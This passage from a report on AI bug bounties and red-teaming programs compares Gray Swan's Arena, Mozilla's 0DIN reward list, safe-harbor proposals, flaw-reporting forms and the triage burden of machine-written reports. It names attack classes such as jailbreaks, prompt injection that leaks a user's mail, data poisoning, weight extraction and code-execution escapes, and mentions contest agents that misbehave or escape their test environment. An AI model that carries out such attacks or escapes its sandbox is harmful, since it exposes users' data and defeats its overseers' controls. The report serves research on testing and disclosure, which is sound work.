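The company also depends on the developers it tests. Forbes BiH lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its customers, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on the late 2025 contest, and their companies had helped design its scenarios. Gray Swan has still published results that put Google, one of its customers, in last place.

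In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks. It funds the tracker itself, has full editorial control, and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. It contrasted the tracker with its private work for AI companies. The sponsored contests fall somewhere between the two and would benefit from the same conflict-of-interest policy.

### The 2026 relaunch

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 contest on prompt injection against agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the money, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The organizers planned to add scenarios each week until November 2. By comparison, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had probably paid out about $2,000 by summer 2026.

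Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the contest a "public bug bounty" on production agent harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent in a real product. Earlier rounds used simplified versions of that software, so this one should give sponsors more useful results.

Fredrikson, now Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to do this work has shrunk. In 2024 the models were easy to trick, and the most successful entrant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents take more technical skill. About 15,000 people still belong to the Arena's Discord channel, but Fredrikson said the number would be falling if Gray Swan had not worked to keep members interested. The new Arena includes beginners' challenges and training certificates. Like Humane Intelligence in its bias contests, Gray Swan has to train some of the outsiders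 it wants to recruit.

The rules require a person to direct each agent. Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent, and it watches for signs that an agent has escaped the test environment. These precautions make sense after the Hugging Face break-in that July. The public contests use models with safeguards. Gray Swan also tests some models without safeguards in private arenas, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

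### Mozilla's 0DIN

0DIN (0Day Investigative Network) accepts reports all year, unlike the contests. Its scope page lists models from more than a dozen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve reporting channels and found that 0DIN accepts reports about any company's system, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept reports only about their own.

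The terms of October 2026 set maximum rewards of $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. 0DIN's *Program Scope* gives prices for particular flaws in models:

| Flaw | Listed reward |
|---|---|
| Extracting a model's weights or design | $15,000 |
| Inserting harmful or misleading content into data a model uses or produces | $5,000 |
| Escaping the limits on a model's ability to run code | $2,500 |
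| Jailbreak | $500 to $1,000 |
| Extracting a model's hidden instructions | $100, but excluded for every model on the list |

The terms allow a higher rating for a serious jailbreak, which could raise the reward to $5,000. They also cover applications, where a prompt injection must lead to an unauthorized action, such as reading or changing someone's data, to qualify.

Two of 0DIN's rules address common complaints about bounties. A researcher can first send a short summary and learn within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might earn, which removes some of the uncertainty of ordinary bounty work. 0DIN also pays for some duplicate reports. For low-severity flaws, the second person to report gets half the reward and the third gets a fifth, so three people who report the same $500 jailbreak would receive $500, $250 and $100. For more serious flaws, people who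 report within seven days of the first finder share the reward.

0DIN ranks contributors on a public leaderboard, but its terms and price list don't give the number of accepted reports or the total paid, so its record is much harder to judge than its prices. As with OpenAI's security bounty, the $15,000 maximum may have little to do with what researchers usually earn.

### When the developer has not agreed

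0DIN is an adversarial program in the Algorithmic Justice League's terms, because it doesn't need the developers' agreement. The Arena can be nearly adversarial too, since its late 2025 contest included models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, companies the paper does not name as partners.

The main advantage of an outside program is that developers can't exclude subjects they would rather not pay for. Of the three sample reports used earlier to compare OpenAI and Google, the jailbreak could earn at least $500 from 0DIN. The injection that leaks a victim's mail would probably earn up to $2,500, much less than Google's maximum for its own products, so a finder would do better to report it to Google. 0DIN is most useful for flaws that developers won't buy. It has no category for the third report, on the biased hiring assistant, so it leaves out bias even though developers don't control it.

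Testers in 0DIN have less protection than those in a company's own bounty. A company can permit people to attack its systems, but Mozilla can't give permission on OpenAI's behalf, and 0DIN's terms contain no safe harbor. 0DIN's testers also have only the same access to released products as customers, whereas the Arena's sponsors have supplied models before release.

Repairs are also less certain. 0DIN contacts the developer only after reaching an agreement with the researcher, and at first sends just an overview, so the developer must ask for the full report. If it doesn't, it may never read the finding 0DIN paid for, and no other organization can fix the model.

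0DIN gives application developers up to 120 days before it publishes a flaw, which puts some pressure on them to fix it. For flaws in models, 0DIN waits until it decides that the flaw no longer matters much for mainstream models. Waiting is safer for the public, but a developer could keep a jailbreak out of public view indefinitely by ignoring it.

### Whether sponsorship counts as adopting the 2020 proposal

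Brundage and colleagues wanted more outside scrutiny of AI systems, and in some respects the Arena provides it better than the companies' own programs. Many more people can take part than in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties, entrants earn money for finding faults in model behavior, and the organizers publish how many people tried and how often they succeeded. An outside organizer can also test competing models on the same tasks, which a company's own bounty normally can't do.

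The case against these contests is that sponsors take on few of a bounty's obligations. A sponsor receives a large set of attacks and can use it however it likes, without the explicit rules recommended in the 2020 proposal. It doesn't have to tell entrants whether it fixed anything. The organizer chooses the scenarios, often with the sponsors' help, so someone who finds a different danger while using a real product can't enter it. The prize pool also caps each sponsor's costs, however many flaws people find.

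Companies that sponsor the Arena seem to deserve credit for partially piloting safety bounties, especially if they pay for prizes and let the organizer publish unflattering results. Companies that supplied models to the 2023 DEF CON event deserve less credit, because they risked little and few participants won anything. 0DIN doesn't count as developers adopting safety bounties, because Mozilla pays for the reports and the developers don't have to respond.

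The case is much weaker for bias. Companies let the public test their chatbots for bias in 2023, but the sponsored contests that followed concentrated on jailbreaks and attacks on agents. Gray Swan's tracker includes bias among its automated benchmarks, but these can measure only problems that researchers already know how to test for, whereas Twitter had paid outsiders to look for problems its researchers had missed.

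## Legal protection and reporting channels for outside testers

Someone who tests an AI product without the developer's permission may lose their account and, in the United States, may face a lawsuit or criminal charges. A bounty's safe harbor removes some of this risk, but often only for the kinds of flaw the bounty covers. Since 2024, researchers have asked companies to extend this protection to people who study model behavior and to accept reports of any kind of flaw.

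### Why testers need permission

The most immediate obstacle for outside testers is the terms of service they accept when they open an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards. Companies wrote these rules to deter misuse, but a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will produce hate speech also breaks them. The company can then close the researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

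"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming," a 2024 paper by 23 researchers, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect people's anonymity, but it describes the case of an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem." Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or refunds, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

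Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it can't show how common suspensions are. They acknowledged that it leaves out people who never started such research because they feared the consequences. They said others may pick safer subjects, such as harmless prompts instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of images.

Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without permission or beyond what it permitted, and many violations are also crimes. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) generally bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works (Federal Register, 2024).

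It is unclear how either law applies to someone who types an unusual prompt into a chatbot they are allowed to use. Longpre and colleagues' examples of legal action against researchers came mainly from conventional computer security. Their closest AI example was OpenAI's claim, in response to a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made this argument as a defendant rather than in a suit against a researcher, but it would still worry people planning similar tests.

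### Protection that ends at a program's scope

A bounty deals with these risks by giving testers permission. GitHub, which hosts software projects, grants a limited exemption from its site policies when research for its bounty would otherwise violate them.

In 2024 most AI companies' safe harbors covered only conventional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Under rules like these, a researcher could expect payment and protection for using a planted email to make an assistant leak private mail, but neither for testing whether the same assistant would give dangerous instructions.

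A bias tester could break the rules even without a jailbreak. To compare 1,000 pairs of job applications, for example, they might have to automate requests or open several accounts. Elazari Bar On had hoped in 2018 that bounties would solve this problem.

Many AI companies do not say whether they accept outside testing. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36 percent of 264 AI companies had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Companies that took a position usually accepted reports of model extraction (90 percent) and prompt injection (71 percent), but fewer accepted reports of harmful output (45 percent), jailbreaks (27 percent) or false answers (17 percent).

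Piao and colleagues also examined 320 publicly recorded incidents involving these companies. Most concerned content safety, whereas the companies' policies focused on technical flaws. The problems that reach the public are therefore often ones that the companies' disclosure programs don't accept.

### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, would protect good-faith research into any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids. The company would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, waive conflicting terms of service, and promise not to sue under the DMCA. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

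Under the second commitment, a technical safe harbor, companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts they had suspended by mistake. They would also run an access program with independent review, and could not reject research because it was against their interests.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or collecting their data, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The proposal's most important condition was that a company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

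The proposal addresses the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers by making protection depend on what people do, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people would have broken the rules and would remain liable.

That works for lawsuits but not for suspensions, because a company must decide quickly whether to block a user who asks about weapons. The researchers suggested letting universities or non-profits approve testers in advance. Each institution would have its own access key and would answer for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could keep control of access and improve their appeals process.

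Approval in advance would prevent more interruptions, but it favors people with institutional connections and would let companies choose only friendly partners. Appeals are open to more people but could leave a researcher without access for weeks. Offering both would cover more testers than either alone.

Even a company that accepted the whole proposal could not protect researchers from prosecution, and some output is illegal to create or possess for any purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments for clear guidelines and, where appropriate, protection from criminal charges.

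### How companies and US authorities responded

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research," though the published paper describes the limits as still somewhat unclear.

In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. Researchers were also seeking an exemption from Section 1201 for work on AI trustworthiness, including bias. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an advocacy group, told the US Copyright Office that the many signatures on an open letter showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect." The signatures are evidence that people are worried, but they don't measure how much research people have abandoned.

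In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused the exemption for AI bias research. Shira Perlmutter, the office's head, agreed that trustworthy AI was important but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. She found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns," Levy reported in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the office must consult, had supported enabling the research.

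Perlmutter seems to have been right about the main problem. A copyright exemption would not have made Midjourney restore anyone's account.

The refusal also gave researchers something they had asked for. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office clarified that three common techniques do not violate Section 1201 by themselves:

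- using prompt injections or jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests

*US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024) reports that Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, welcomed the ruling and said companies had often used the DMCA against security researchers. But the ruling doesn't affect the CFAA or terms of service. Section 1201 of the DMCA probably still forbids breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

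The Justice Department has offered more protection to security researchers than to people who study model behavior. In 2022 it announced that it would not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research, but the policy does not stop companies from suing. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." The department had supported protection for AI research during the copyright proceeding and said it was exploring protection under the CFAA. In January 2026, HackerOne was still waiting for guidance on CFAA protection.

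### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

That month HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue them over authorized work.

The new safe harbor covers tests of model behavior, including attempts to bypass safeguards. According to HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, a company should not decide by itself whether someone acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw protection retroactively. The rule on judging good faith meets the condition that Longpre and colleagues had considered most important.

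Adopting the safe harbor does not change a program's scope, so a company can protect jailbreak research without paying for it. This is a useful compromise for companies that don't want thousands of bounty claims about model behavior. Researchers still aren't paid for this work, but they no longer have to take a legal risk to do it.

New programs on HackerOne get the older security safe harbor by default, but companies have to opt into the AI version. That version covers only systems the company owns or controls, so an employer that built a hiring tool on another company's model could presumably authorize tests of the tool but not of the underlying model.

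In its announcement, HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer but did not say which customers would adopt the new safe harbor. CyberScoop asked Anthropic and OpenAI for comment and got no reply. The announcement also did not mention appeals for suspended accounts, a central part of the 2024 proposal.

### Disclosure rules for flaws in models

Permission to test is of limited use if nobody will assess the results. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to problems that don't fit the definition of a security vulnerability. It defines a flaw as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated purpose and limits.

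Individual errors often mean little under this definition because everyone expects models to make some. A report that a spam filter missed one email gives the developer little to fix, but a report of an easy method that gets any email past the filter is valuable. With claims of bias, a misleading selection of cases can make a sound model look unfair. A company can also reject a valid report by citing statistics that outsiders can't check.

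Cattell and colleagues propose that developers publish more detailed descriptions of what each model is for, and that an independent panel settle disputes. A biased hiring assistant could then count as flawed because it failed at its stated job, even with no attacker involved.

A developer might avoid reports by describing a model's purpose narrowly. The proposal partly prevents this by expanding the scope when many people use a model in ways its developer did not foresee. A contest at DEF CON in 2024 tested the approach, with an independent panel for disputes. Visitors tried to disprove claims about the OLMo model.

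In 2025, Longpre and others argued for outside flaw reporting in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The developers of FLARE-AI, a reporting tool, drew on this work when they decided to accept every kind of flaw. Reporters therefore don't have to decide whether a problem is a security bug, a safety hazard or unfair treatment to know where to send it. Recipients must do more sorting, so the form has to collect better information.

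### What the FLARE-AI study found

In the FLARE-AI study, published in June 2026, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many AI researchers did not know about existing channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even fewer knew about organizations that coordinate reports of software flaws, such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the non-profit MITRE.

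People who knew where to look still had trouble working out what each reporting system accepted. OpenAI had overlapping channels for some problems. Google described four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three in its bounty. Some developers had two or three email addresses for different reports. The researchers thought this confusion contributed to people posting jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

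The forms also varied widely in length, as these eight examples show.

| Reporting system | Covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI program | Its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | Its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
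| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to people who fear a suspension or whose reports might reveal something private, as participants in the Queer in AI workshop had pointed out. But anonymous reporters are harder to contact for details and harder to pay.

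Nine systems allowed public disclosure in the sense that they had some route to publication. These included OpenAI's security bounty, although the company can withhold permission to publish. Eight systems coordinated with other organizations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

A person who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to notify each company separately. Reporting the same prompt injection to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would require filling in three forms, with 17 or 18 required fields in total. The forms would not take long, but the reporter would also have to read three sets of rules and might have to accept three different restrictions on publication.

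The team built FLARE-AI to reduce this work. The form has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. The person reporting first answers whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this.

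Someone could use FLARE-AI to report a biased hiring assistant even if no attacker was involved. The report would describe a real-world incident if applicants had already lost out on jobs, and a hazard otherwise. The tool doesn't oblige the developer to reply, fix the problem or pay, and it provides no legal protection. The team had tested early versions with security researchers but had not yet measured whether the tool led to more reports or faster fixes.

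### The case for and against non-disclosure terms

Testers in private programs often give up the right to discuss what they find, as those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties do. A broad nondisclosure agreement can stop them from publishing a paper, warning users or telling outsiders that a fix has failed. It can also stop testers who found nothing from describing what they tried.

Developers' best reason for secrecy is that a published jailbreak may give criminals a working method. For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic asks finders to coordinate when they publish, to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. But a jailbreak may keep working after any fix, so there may be no safe date to publish it.

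The list of forbidden questions in a biology bounty can be sensitive too, because it may show which information the company considers most useful for making a weapon. If the list leaked, people could also prepare for the test, and the company would learn less from it. Both are good reasons to keep the list and successful prompts confidential for longer than the 90 days Longpre and colleagues suggested as the usual period.

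A company may also want secrecy for less respectable reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment. The agreement binds only the people who signed it, so someone else may find the same jailbreak and post it online while the tester who reported it first must stay silent. The agreement still reduces the number of people who might publish a method, but it can't keep the method secret indefinitely.

The danger also varies with the subject. A working method for extracting weapons instructions could help someone kill people. A study showing that a hiring assistant ranks women lower would mostly help applicants and employers, so after having time to respond, a company would have little justification for suppressing the study.

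The strongest objection to a broad confidentiality agreement is that it may prevent testers from warning other developers. If a jailbreak found in one company's private bounty also worked on a competitor's model, a tester who had agreed to keep all findings confidential would need the first company's permission to report it to the competitor, directly or through FLARE-AI. The first company might have little commercial reason to give it. An exception for confidential reports to other affected developers, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, would let those developers protect their users without making the method public.

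## How the programs differ, and why companies adopted the idea slowly

Among the programs compared here, Twitter's contest is still the only public bias bounty that a company has run on its own product.

| Program | Year | Paid for | Who could enter | Top reward | Known payouts | What was published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Bias and other harms from a cropping tool | Anyone with a HackerOne account | $3,500 | $7,000 | Winners and findings, but no scores |
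| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | Models that label faces fairly | Anyone | $6,000 | Unknown; $16,000 offered | No results found |
| OpenAI security bounty | From 2023 | Security flaws | Anyone | About $172,000 with bonuses | 409 rewards by March 2026 | Number of rewards and recent average |
| Google's AI bounties | From 2023 | Security flaws and abuse | Anyone; some events by invitation | $30,000 with bonuses | Over $430,000 by October 2025 | Totals; finders may publish after notice |
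| DEF CON event | 2023 | Chatbot errors, bias and other faults | Visitors | A graphics processor | No cash | Conversations and totals, without company names |
| Defense Department | 2024 | Biased chatbot answers | People in the United States | $9,000 | Unknown; $24,000 offered | Little beyond the winner's account |
| Bugcrowd's bias service | From 2024 | Bias in a customer's model | Vetted testers | Customer decides | Unknown | Nothing |
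| Humane Intelligence | 2024–2025 | Mostly data analysis and models | Almost anyone | At least $2,000 | Unknown; about $10,000 offered per contest | Winners |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounties | From 2024 | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted testers; anyone for one week | $35,000 | $55,000 in the public week; otherwise unknown | Results of three tests |
| Gray Swan's Arena | From 2024 | Jailbreaks and attacks on agents | Anyone, in public contests | Shared pools of up to $300,000 | Over $370,000 by June 2025 | Totals and success rates; few attacks |
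| OpenAI biology bounties | From 2025 | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Accepted testers | $50,000 | Unknown | No results |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | From 2026 | Mainly attacks on agents | Anyone | $7,500 | Probably about $2,000 by summer 2026 | Number of rewards and recent average |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Terms of 2026 | Flaws in other companies' models | Outside researchers | $15,000 | Unknown | A leaderboard; some flaws after a delay |

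Companies pay the public mainly for security flaws. Their largest standing rewards for model behavior are for universal jailbreaks, and usually only accepted testers can compete for these rewards. Outside organizers often run the contests that pay the public for finding other faults in model behavior.

OpenAI's $500,000 contest on Kaggle is an exception, but it tested an open-weight model, which people can download and examine without the company's help.

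OpenAI had also paid for reports about ChatGPT's answers before it opened its security bounty. Patrick Levermore describes the 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest in a report on safety bounties that he wrote for the think tank Rethink Priorities in the first half of 2023. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and gave 20 people $500 each in credit for using its models. A third of the score was for revealing harms that could arise in ordinary use, which could have included bias. OpenAI had not published the entries when Levermore wrote the report.

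Companies rarely explain why they haven't started a program, so most of the explanations below rest on what they chose to pay for. Weak incentives best explain the lack of bias bounties. Ease of measurement helps explain which kinds of model behavior companies paid people to report. The cost of triage, fear of publicity, the danger of the findings and the alternatives to bounties seem to have had more effect on the form of the programs.

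### Who bears the cost of the harm

A company can lose customers after a data breach, and the law may require it to disclose the breach. A security bounty is a cheap way to avoid some of that damage. Kayser-Bril argued in 2021 that companies had no such reason to pay for bias reports. The people affected were not paying customers, and the agencies that enforce discrimination law lacked money and could not assess algorithms. France had set up an expert group to support its regulators, but it had only about twenty people.

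Kucenko and colleagues cite Rotterdam, which used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud. The predictions led the city to investigate young single mothers with limited Dutch in particular, and it wrongly reduced some people's benefits. People on welfare can't take their business elsewhere the way a company's customers might after a breach.

Amazon had more at stake when it abandoned a recruiting tool that penalized résumés containing terms associated with women. It had trained the tool on résumés it had received, and relying on the results would have led the company to turn away good candidates.

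Official advice did not change companies' incentives much. NIST recommended bias bounties in its playbook for managing AI risks, as did the British government in its framework for automated decision-making, but companies did not have to follow either recommendation. Forrester wrongly forecast that many major companies would offer such programs in 2022. That error is weak evidence for any particular explanation of the slow adoption, because we would expect it under all six.

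That explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI offers $50,000 for a jailbreak that might help someone make a biological weapon, whose victims need not be its customers either. The important factor seems to be whether anyone can hold the company to account. Anthropic had committed in its own policy to making such jailbreaks difficult, and it used its bounties as evidence that it had done so. It opened its cyber program within weeks of the US government restrictions that led it to suspend Fable 5. None of the bias bounties had a comparable commitment or government action behind it.

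One of Levermore's interviewees thought AI companies already had enough incentive to reduce misuse. Levermore expected market forces to do more about misuse than about misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, but less than society would want. This prediction was fairly good, since companies now pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon, while Google's AI program excludes alignment issues.

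Twitter's contest is the main counterexample to the incentives explanation, because the company paid for bias reports without facing a fine. But it had received months of bad press, and its chief executive supported the ethics team. When new management dissolved the team, the company stopped running such contests. In 2023 Levermore observed that only people who already cared a lot about AI bias had pursued bias bounties. Later events fit this well, since members of Twitter's team went on to run contests at Bias Buccaneers and Humane Intelligence.

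The difference in rewards is well documented, but the companies' motives are inferred. OpenAI and Google cited the nature of the flaws as their reason for excluding model behavior and did not mention who bears the harm.

### How to measure the harm

Security teams share rough scales for rating severity, but the organizers of Twitter's contest had to invent one in a few weeks. A company that can't judge how severe a finding is will struggle to decide how much to pay for it.

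Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they are hard to rate and duplicates are hard to recognize. The same difficulties may explain why companies were slow to adopt bias bounties, but this is an inference from the trouble that contest organizers had.

Organizers of earlier AI prizes had told Levermore that precise criteria attract more skilled people. The Rethink Priorities report therefore suggested prizes of up to $1 million for showing that a model had a dangerous capability defined in advance, but at most $10,000 where a panel would judge entries subjectively. The companies' rewards in the table follow the same pattern, with smaller sums. OpenAI offers $50,000 for passing a preset biology test and at most $7,500 in its safety bounty, where staff assess the harm in each report.

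Loose criteria can lead to entries of little use. One researcher felt that none of the 1,500 entries to the ChatGPT Feedback Contest had told OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, although they did supply more examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed mistakes in setting up the contest, and would in future ask each entrant for a portfolio of examples of one problem. Such portfolios would be particularly useful for bias.

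Still, companies pay for security flaws even though people often disagree about them. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source data transfer program with billions of installations. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he writes that both AI tools and human reporters have trouble telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability and judging how severe it is. If security bounties can work despite this disagreement, an imperfect scale shouldn't rule out a bias bounty.

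Organizers can also manage without a complete severity scale. Bugcrowd sells a severity rating for bias. Gray Swan's main rankings count successful attacks regardless of severity. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR AI, suggested to Levermore that bounty hunters could propose a problem before investigating it. For example, a hunter might offer to show that a chatbot flatters users more or less depending on their apparent gender. The organizer would review the method and set a prize for a successful demonstration, and the hunter could then decide whether the work was worth doing.

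Gleave's idea seems well suited to bias, because the organizer has to price only one study at a time. It would also let entrants suggest problems the organizer had not thought of. Kucenko and colleagues point out that a definition of bias has to be precise enough to guide entrants without excluding biases that nobody expected. None of the programs in the table works quite the way Gleave describes, though 0DIN gives researchers an early estimate of what they might earn for a flaw.

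The lack of a scale is therefore a better explanation for why companies started with jailbreak tests than for why they never moved on to bias. The 2022 framework for checking bias claims automatically had limits, but it gave companies a measurable place to start, and none of the programs in the table used it.

### The cost of triage

Sorting reports can cost much more than paying for the good ones. The cost of finding each valid report is easy to calculate:

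**staff hours per valid report = staff hours per report ÷ share of reports that are valid**

Хакер's *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026) reports that three or four members of the curl project's seven-person security team checked each report, which took from 30 minutes to three hours. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15 percent to below 5 percent, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

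Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a year, and three people each spend an hour on every report. The first two columns below use curl's earlier and later shares of valid reports. The third assumes that reports become accurate again, but that there are twice as many and each takes twice as long to check.

| | Moderate quality | Mostly false | Accurate but numerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
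| Share valid | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Staff hours per report | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Valid reports | 150 | 50 | 300 |
| Total staff hours | 3,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Staff hours per valid report | 20 | 60 | 40 |

If an hour of staff time costs $100, each valid report in the second column costs $6,000 to find, about ten times the average award in OpenAI's security bounty in spring 2026. Each valid report costs less in the third column, but the total work is four times as much. A company could hire more people to do that work, but a small volunteer project might have to close its program.

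Bias reports would probably take longer to check, because someone has to examine the design of a study and repeat it. If each check took 16 staff hours and 5 percent of reports were valid, the company would spend 320 hours, or $32,000 at $100 an hour, to find each valid one.

A contest can avoid most of this work because the company only has to pick the entries it likes best, whereas in a standing bounty it has to decide whether each report deserves payment. According to Levermore, OpenAI staff spent roughly two days on the criteria for the ChatGPT Feedback Contest and a few more on judging. If judging took one person five eight-hour days, each of the 1,500 entries got less than two minutes on average. This saved staff time, but it may be another reason the company learned so little.

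### Machine-written reports

AI tools have made bounty reports much easier to write, but recipients still have to check whether they are true. Curl's experience with this problem is the best documented.

Curl's bug bounty had drawn plenty of useless reports even before AI tools made the problem worse. By early 2024, when Stenberg first complained publicly about AI-generated reports, the bounty had received 415 reports, according to CNews' *Разработчик суперпопулярной утилиты для Linux перестал выплачивать деньги* (2026). Of these, 64 described real vulnerabilities, 77 described ordinary bugs, and the remaining two-thirds were worthless. In 2025 the number of reports rose sharply and the share of valid ones fell.

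In January 2026 the curl team received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. Curl closed its bounty at the end of the month, after paying more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities since 2019. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith."

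The false reports then almost disappeared, but the team's workload grew. In March curl returned to the HackerOne platform, apparently without resuming the payments. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were better and more numerous from then on. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so its members could rest.

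In October, Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. Most were accurate but much too long. In another post, Stenberg wrote that about 43 percent of the reports earlier in 2026 had described ordinary bugs that were not vulnerabilities. In the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg wrote that each issue takes hours to days to assess and that better reports take longer. Stenberg also listed duplicates as a problem, because several people run the same tools on the same code.

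It is hard to tell how much curl gained by ending the payments, because AI tools were improving at the same time. Google's experience suggests that money still attracts bad reports. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty because of a rise in automated submissions. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes the company as saying that "the vast majority" of these "are not valid." Google promised an update in early 2027. Its case is not directly comparable to curl's, since Google may count ordinary bugs as invalid, while Stenberg distinguishes them from false reports.

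The Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies had funded since 2012, also stopped taking submissions in spring 2026. Of its payouts, 80 percent had gone to finding flaws and 20 percent to helping fix them. HackerOne said that AI-assisted research was finding more flaws, faster, and that this balance had to change, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Intel suspended a bounty that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* that experts suspect AI-generated reports were the reason, but Intel has not confirmed this.

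The increase has brought many useful reports too. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76 percent more than a year earlier, and about a quarter were valid and exploitable, according to figures attributed to the company in *What Happened to HackerOne?* on the security blog The CyberSec Guru. That would be nearly 12,000 valid reports.

These events came too late to explain why companies ignored bias bounties in 2022 or why OpenAI excluded model behavior in 2023. Companies could still have feared a flood of reports in those years, as Rubinovitz had expected in 2018, but neither OpenAI nor Google gave that as its main reason. The work of triage better explains why the jailbreak bounties restricted entry. Anthropic said in 2024 that starting with invited participants would help it give timely feedback.

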